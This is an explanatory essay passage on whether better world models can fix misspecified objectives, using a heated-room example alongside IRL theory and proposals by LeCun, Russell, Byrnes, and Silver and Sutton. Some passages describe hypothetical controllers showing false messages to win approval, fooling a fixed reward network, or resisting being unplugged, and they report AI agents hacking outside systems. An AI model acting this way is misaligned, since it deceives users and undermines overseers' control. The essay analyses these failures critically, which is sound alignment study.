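Designers can also add constraints. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a machine leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, and its objective values the remaining ones correctly, any gain in the specified objective is a true gain. Someone must still identify the omitted attributes, and Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints. The machine must also predict its effect on each attribute, so the constraints work better as its model improves. For example, a heater can keep the humidity constant only if its model includes humidity.

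## Could learning about the world ever be enough to fix the objective?

In case B of the heated room, a year of temperature readings could not reveal that the 24 °C target was wrong, because the log left out the people who wanted 21 °C. But people are part of the world too. A larger model that included them would predict that at 24 °C they take off their jumpers, open a window and complain to the landlord. Perhaps, then, the controller needs only a better model and no separate source of objectives. The argument has three premises:

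1. What people want is a fact about the world, like the warmth that a unit of heat adds to a room.
2. What people want affects what they do, so a model that predicts people well enough must capture it.
3. A controller could plan by the model's prediction of what people want, instead of by a target that somebody wrote down.

If all three are true, objective misspecification is a special case of model error, and better prediction will correct it.

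The second premise has some practical support. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods that infer preferences from choices. In one case, researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and used it to recommend routes, which improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. In another, economists estimated what Danish car buyers value, then predicted how they would respond to taxes with little precedent in Denmark. Both kinds of method assume that people choose what they value most given their beliefs, apart from some randomness.

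The first premise is less secure because there may be no single fact about people's values for a model to learn. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions. Even if there is such a fact, predicting people's actions may not reveal it.

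### Different goals, same actions

Suppose a visitor delivers 3 units of heat when the temperature is 18 °C. The visitor may want 21 °C and believe, correctly, that each unit adds 1 °C. Or the visitor may want 24 °C and believe that each unit adds 2 °C. Watching the same visitor at other temperatures would distinguish between these two explanations, but not between all possible explanations.

| Visitor | Heat at 18 °C | Heat at 20 °C | Heat at 21 °C |
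|---|---|---|---|
| Wants 21 °C, believes a unit adds 1 °C | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants 24 °C, believes a unit adds 2 °C | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Wants 24 °C, believes a unit adds 1 °C and the room warms another 3 °C by itself | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants to be as far from 21 °C as possible, and always picks the worst action for that goal | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first, third and fourth visitors act the same way at every temperature. The fourth is absurd, but the record of heat and temperature doesn't rule it out.

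Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version. They describe a person as a reward function R plus a *planner* p, which is everything that turns goals into actions, including false beliefs and bad habits. The pair fits the person's behaviour π if p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

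In the theorem, the observer already knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation, but still cannot determine the person's goals. Observing the person in more situations cannot help, because the observer can already predict their behaviour in all of them. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, acting on an inferred goal can lead to at least half of the worst possible loss, for the same reason that Everitt and colleagues gave for faulty reward sensors.

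Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They prove that three useless explanations are always among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and takes the largest immediate reward.
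- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and takes the smallest immediate reward.

They also prove that every sensible explanation has a reversed version of about the same length, as with the first and fourth visitors. The reversed version only adds a minus sign to the goal and another to the planner. Both proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short to write.

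They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is noticeably more complex than the useless ones. They argue that it must record which of a person's habits are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most observers call this a bias, but not when people pay more for chocolate that tastes better, and a list of purchases doesn't record that distinction.

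One objection to this argument is that people's actions presumably come from something like goals and planning, so the sensible explanation might also be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. Similarly, physicists could always replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, yet they still find laws. This objection weakens the conjecture, but it doesn't rule out the explanation in which the goal is reversed. If a goal and its opposite have almost the same length, the choice between them depends on only a few bits.

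The theorem also covers only behaviour. A detailed model of the brain might show how the visitor reaches a decision and rule out a planner that reverses everything twice. But someone would still have to decide which processes in the brain count as goals. A smoker may have both a craving and a wish to quit, and finding both in the brain would not settle which one a helper should serve.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring people's goals requires *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to value or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree when they judge one another's goals, so they must share many such assumptions. The task therefore isn't hopeless, but a machine needs more than accurate predictions to do it.

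### How wrong can the assumptions be?

Even the usual assumption that people act nearly optimally leaves some ambiguity about their reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that many reward functions produce the same expert behaviour, even when the observer knows the dynamics and the discount factor. One way to construct them is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The additions cancel along a path, apart from a term for the starting state, so every policy keeps its rank. This ambiguity is harmless unless the dynamics or discount factor turns out to be wrong.

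*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyzes which errors the standard assumptions about human behavior can tolerate. The assumption that people always act optimally tolerates none. The *Boltzmann* assumption, that a person's probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value, tolerates some. Under it, the inferred reward still identifies the best policies if people try every action sometimes and choose the best ones most often. But no standard assumption guarantees that the inferred reward identifies the best policies if the observer has the wrong dynamics or discount factor.

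That first paper required the inferred reward to have exactly the right optimal policies and assumed that a small error in the dynamics would do little harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that this isn't guaranteed. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank all policies identically. The observer cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large, no matter how small the error in the dynamics is.

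An example shows how this can happen. Suppose pressing a button warms the room 51% of the time, but the observer's model says 50%. Now add a term to the inferred reward that pays 1,000 points whenever the button works and subtracts 1,000 whenever it doesn't. In the observer's model the term averages zero, so it changes no predicted behaviour and no demonstration can count against it. With the true probability, each press is worth

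0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20 points

If the room's comfort is worth only a few points, a controller with this reward would press the button all day, but only after somebody corrected the model from 50% to 51%.

This is a worst case. A method that prefers small rewards would never add such a term, and the 2022 paper notes that limiting the candidate rewards can remove some of the negative results. But someone has to supply that limit, which is another assumption. Real data can also produce more ordinary errors. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel models, warns that when a model leaves something out, the inferred reward can partly reflect people's beliefs and constraints. For example, a commuter may avoid a bridge because they don't know it has reopened, and a model that ignores what commuters know could infer that they dislike the bridge.

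### When some goals are known

An observer who knows what people are trying to do can infer what they believe. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this into a method. They assume that a person chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q), where

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V is the value of the next state, and E averages over the next states that the *person* expects. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the person's expectations are correct and solve for the reward R. Reddy and colleagues instead supply R for some practice tasks and solve for the expectations. They then use those expectations to infer the person's goals in new tasks.

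An experimenter could ask each visitor in the table to bring the heated room from 18 °C to 21 °C. The first would deliver 3 units and the second 1.5. The third would deliver nothing, because they expect the room to warm by 3 °C on its own. If the second visitor later delivers 3 units at 18 °C for their own comfort, the experimenter can infer that they want 24 °C. One practice task is usually not enough, because an observer could explain any action in it by assuming that the person expects every action to reach the goal.

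In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of users with false beliefs about the dynamics, but it succeeded when it used the beliefs the new method had inferred. An alternative that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the new method.

Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The landing site was known and could be in any of nine places. The players' actions made more sense for a slower game than the one they were playing. An assistant then used the inferred beliefs to work out where each player was trying to go and chose an action that would take the craft there in the actual game. With its help, the players made significantly more successful landings and crashed less. On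 a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This is good evidence that a machine can separate some goals from some false beliefs. But the human experiment tested assistance with landing, and only the simulations tested whether the method could recover an unknown reward. The models of belief were also small, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the continuous tasks. Reddy and colleagues report that without known rewards, learning the right beliefs is usually too difficult. Somebody therefore has to supply information about people's goals in some tasks before the method can extend it to others.

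### Telling the controller what to act on

Even if a model represents everyone's preferences correctly, the controller won't necessarily act on them. In case B, a perfect model might predict that someone will open the window when the room reaches 23 °C. A controller with a target of 24 °C could use this prediction to deliver extra heat in advance and hold the room at a temperature people dislike. The third premise therefore needs a designer to connect the prediction of people's wants to the planning cost, a requirement called the *designation problem*.

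The designer also has to choose whose wants count, and how. Suppose two people want 21 °C and a third wants 24 °C. The best target depends on the rule for combining their preferences:

| What the controller minimises | Target (°C) |
|---|---|
| The sum of everyone's distances from their preferred temperature | 21 |
| The sum of the squares of those distances | 22 |
| The distance for the person who is worst off | 22.5 |

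The facts about the three people are the same in every row. A model could predict which rule they would vote for, but the designer would first have to decide that a vote should settle the matter and choose who may vote.

Even finding the right quantity in a learned model is hard. A model that predicts people may contain features that track what they say, what they do and what they later regret, with no label showing which of these is "what they want". An engineer could train a small network to read people's wants from the features, but this requires examples with correct answers, which usually come from people's reports or approval.

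What people approve of can differ from what benefits them. Suppose a room has a button that people press when they are comfortable. At 21 °C, 90% of people press it. If a wall display also shows a message that the heater has cut their energy bill by 40%, 95% press it, whether or not the message is true. A controller that maximises predicted presses will show the message even when it is false. More data on presses will not change this, because the controller's predictions are already correct.

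Asking people again after the bill arrives would expose this particular trick. Designers could go further and have the model predict what people would approve if they knew all the consequences. But almost nobody knows them all, so the log would contain few cases to check these predictions against. The designers would also have to decide how to present the information, since the presentation can change what people approve.

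### A separate cost module

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doesn't expect prediction to supply the objective. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, proposes a machine that learns a world model by prediction and has a separate module for costs. It also has modules for perception, memory and choosing actions, and one that configures the others for each task. The task cost measures how far a predicted outcome is from the goal. *Guardrail costs*, which the machine cannot change, are meant to keep it safe. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

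task cost at the end of the plan + guardrail costs at every step

LeCun describes this as identical to model predictive control, and contrasts it with language models, which developers try to make safe through further training. One advantage of the design is that engineers can inspect or replace the cost function without retraining the world model, as Nagabandi and colleagues did with their robots. A limit on temperature, or on the force a robot arm applies, would also cover plans that nobody had thought of, as long as the model predicted them accurately and the penalty outweighed any benefit to the task.

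But the machine still needs the right costs, and LeCun's proposal for learning doesn't correct wrong ones. In the lecture, he recommends reinforcement learning only when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome, and then only to adjust the world model or the *critic*, which estimates future costs. In case B, every plan produces the predicted outcome, so reinforcement learning would never begin.

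Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of model-based reinforcement learning, argues that nobody knows how to write costs that would make a machine of this kind both capable and controllable. In an earlier description of his design, LeCun suggested drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, and social drives such as enjoying praise and disliking human suffering. Byrnes points out that a robot that minimises the risk of running out of power has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Social drives might counteract this, but LeCun's description covers them in only a few phrases. If engineers trained a network to recognise happy people and used it as a fixed cost, a strong planner could search for situations that fool the network.

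A fixed cost function also conflicts with a world model that keeps learning, because further training may change the meaning of the internal numbers that a guardrail refers to, as in the ontological crises described earlier.

Byrnes calls the problem unsolved but not impossible. The innate drives that make most people care about others show that some mechanism works. Byrnes guesses that a description of all such human drives would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code, but nobody has written that code. LeCun's confidence that suitable guardrails exist is also a conjecture for any machine that acts widely in human society. It is much better supported for machines with narrow tasks and measurable hazards.

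LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In an October 2026 interview with Forlini, he called recent cases of AI agents hacking outside systems "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed test environments. Better containment would probably have prevented much of the harm. But an agent that does exactly what it was told and still breaks into another company's systems has a misspecified objective, and containment limits the damage without correcting the objective. Anthropic, in assessing its own incidents (described earlier), blamed the models' reckless pursuit of the task as well as the faulty test configuration.

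### Keeping the objective open

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a machine that is meant to satisfy people's preferences but starts out uncertain about what they are, as in the assistance games described earlier. This addresses part of the designation problem, because the machine is instructed to act on people's preferences as well as predict them. Designers still have to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them.

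The machine also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it. If that assumption is wrong, the machine can become confident in the wrong objective. In the earlier example, visitors want 21 °C but overestimate the heater's effect, so the machine infers a target of 19.5 °C. If each visit also contains a random error of about 1 °C, then after 100 visits that all start at 18 °C, the machine's estimate has a standard error of only 0.1 °C but is centred 1.5 °C below what people want. The machine then has little reason to accept a correction. Designers can delay this by including more possible explanations of human behaviour, but the machine will then learn more slowly and ask more questions.

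In a 2025 essay, reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose another approach, in which agents learn mainly from rewards measured in the world and user feedback determines which measurements count. An agent that helps someone get fitter might base its reward on heart rate, sleep and steps, and change the mix if the user is unhappy with the results. In case B, complaints about the heat would lower the target. This works only if the complaints change the reward. A controller that used them only to train its model would get better at predicting complaints but would still aim for 24 °C.

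Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad reward step by step, much as they revise the goals they set for one another, and they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. The method gives the machine new information about the objective, but it also makes user satisfaction the top-level goal. An agent that can predict its users may then find it easier to influence their feedback than to help them, as with the false message about the energy bill. Byrnes has raised a similar objection. Correcting the reward through complaints also takes time. People can cool an overheated room within the hour, but a complaint about an action with permanent effects may come too late.
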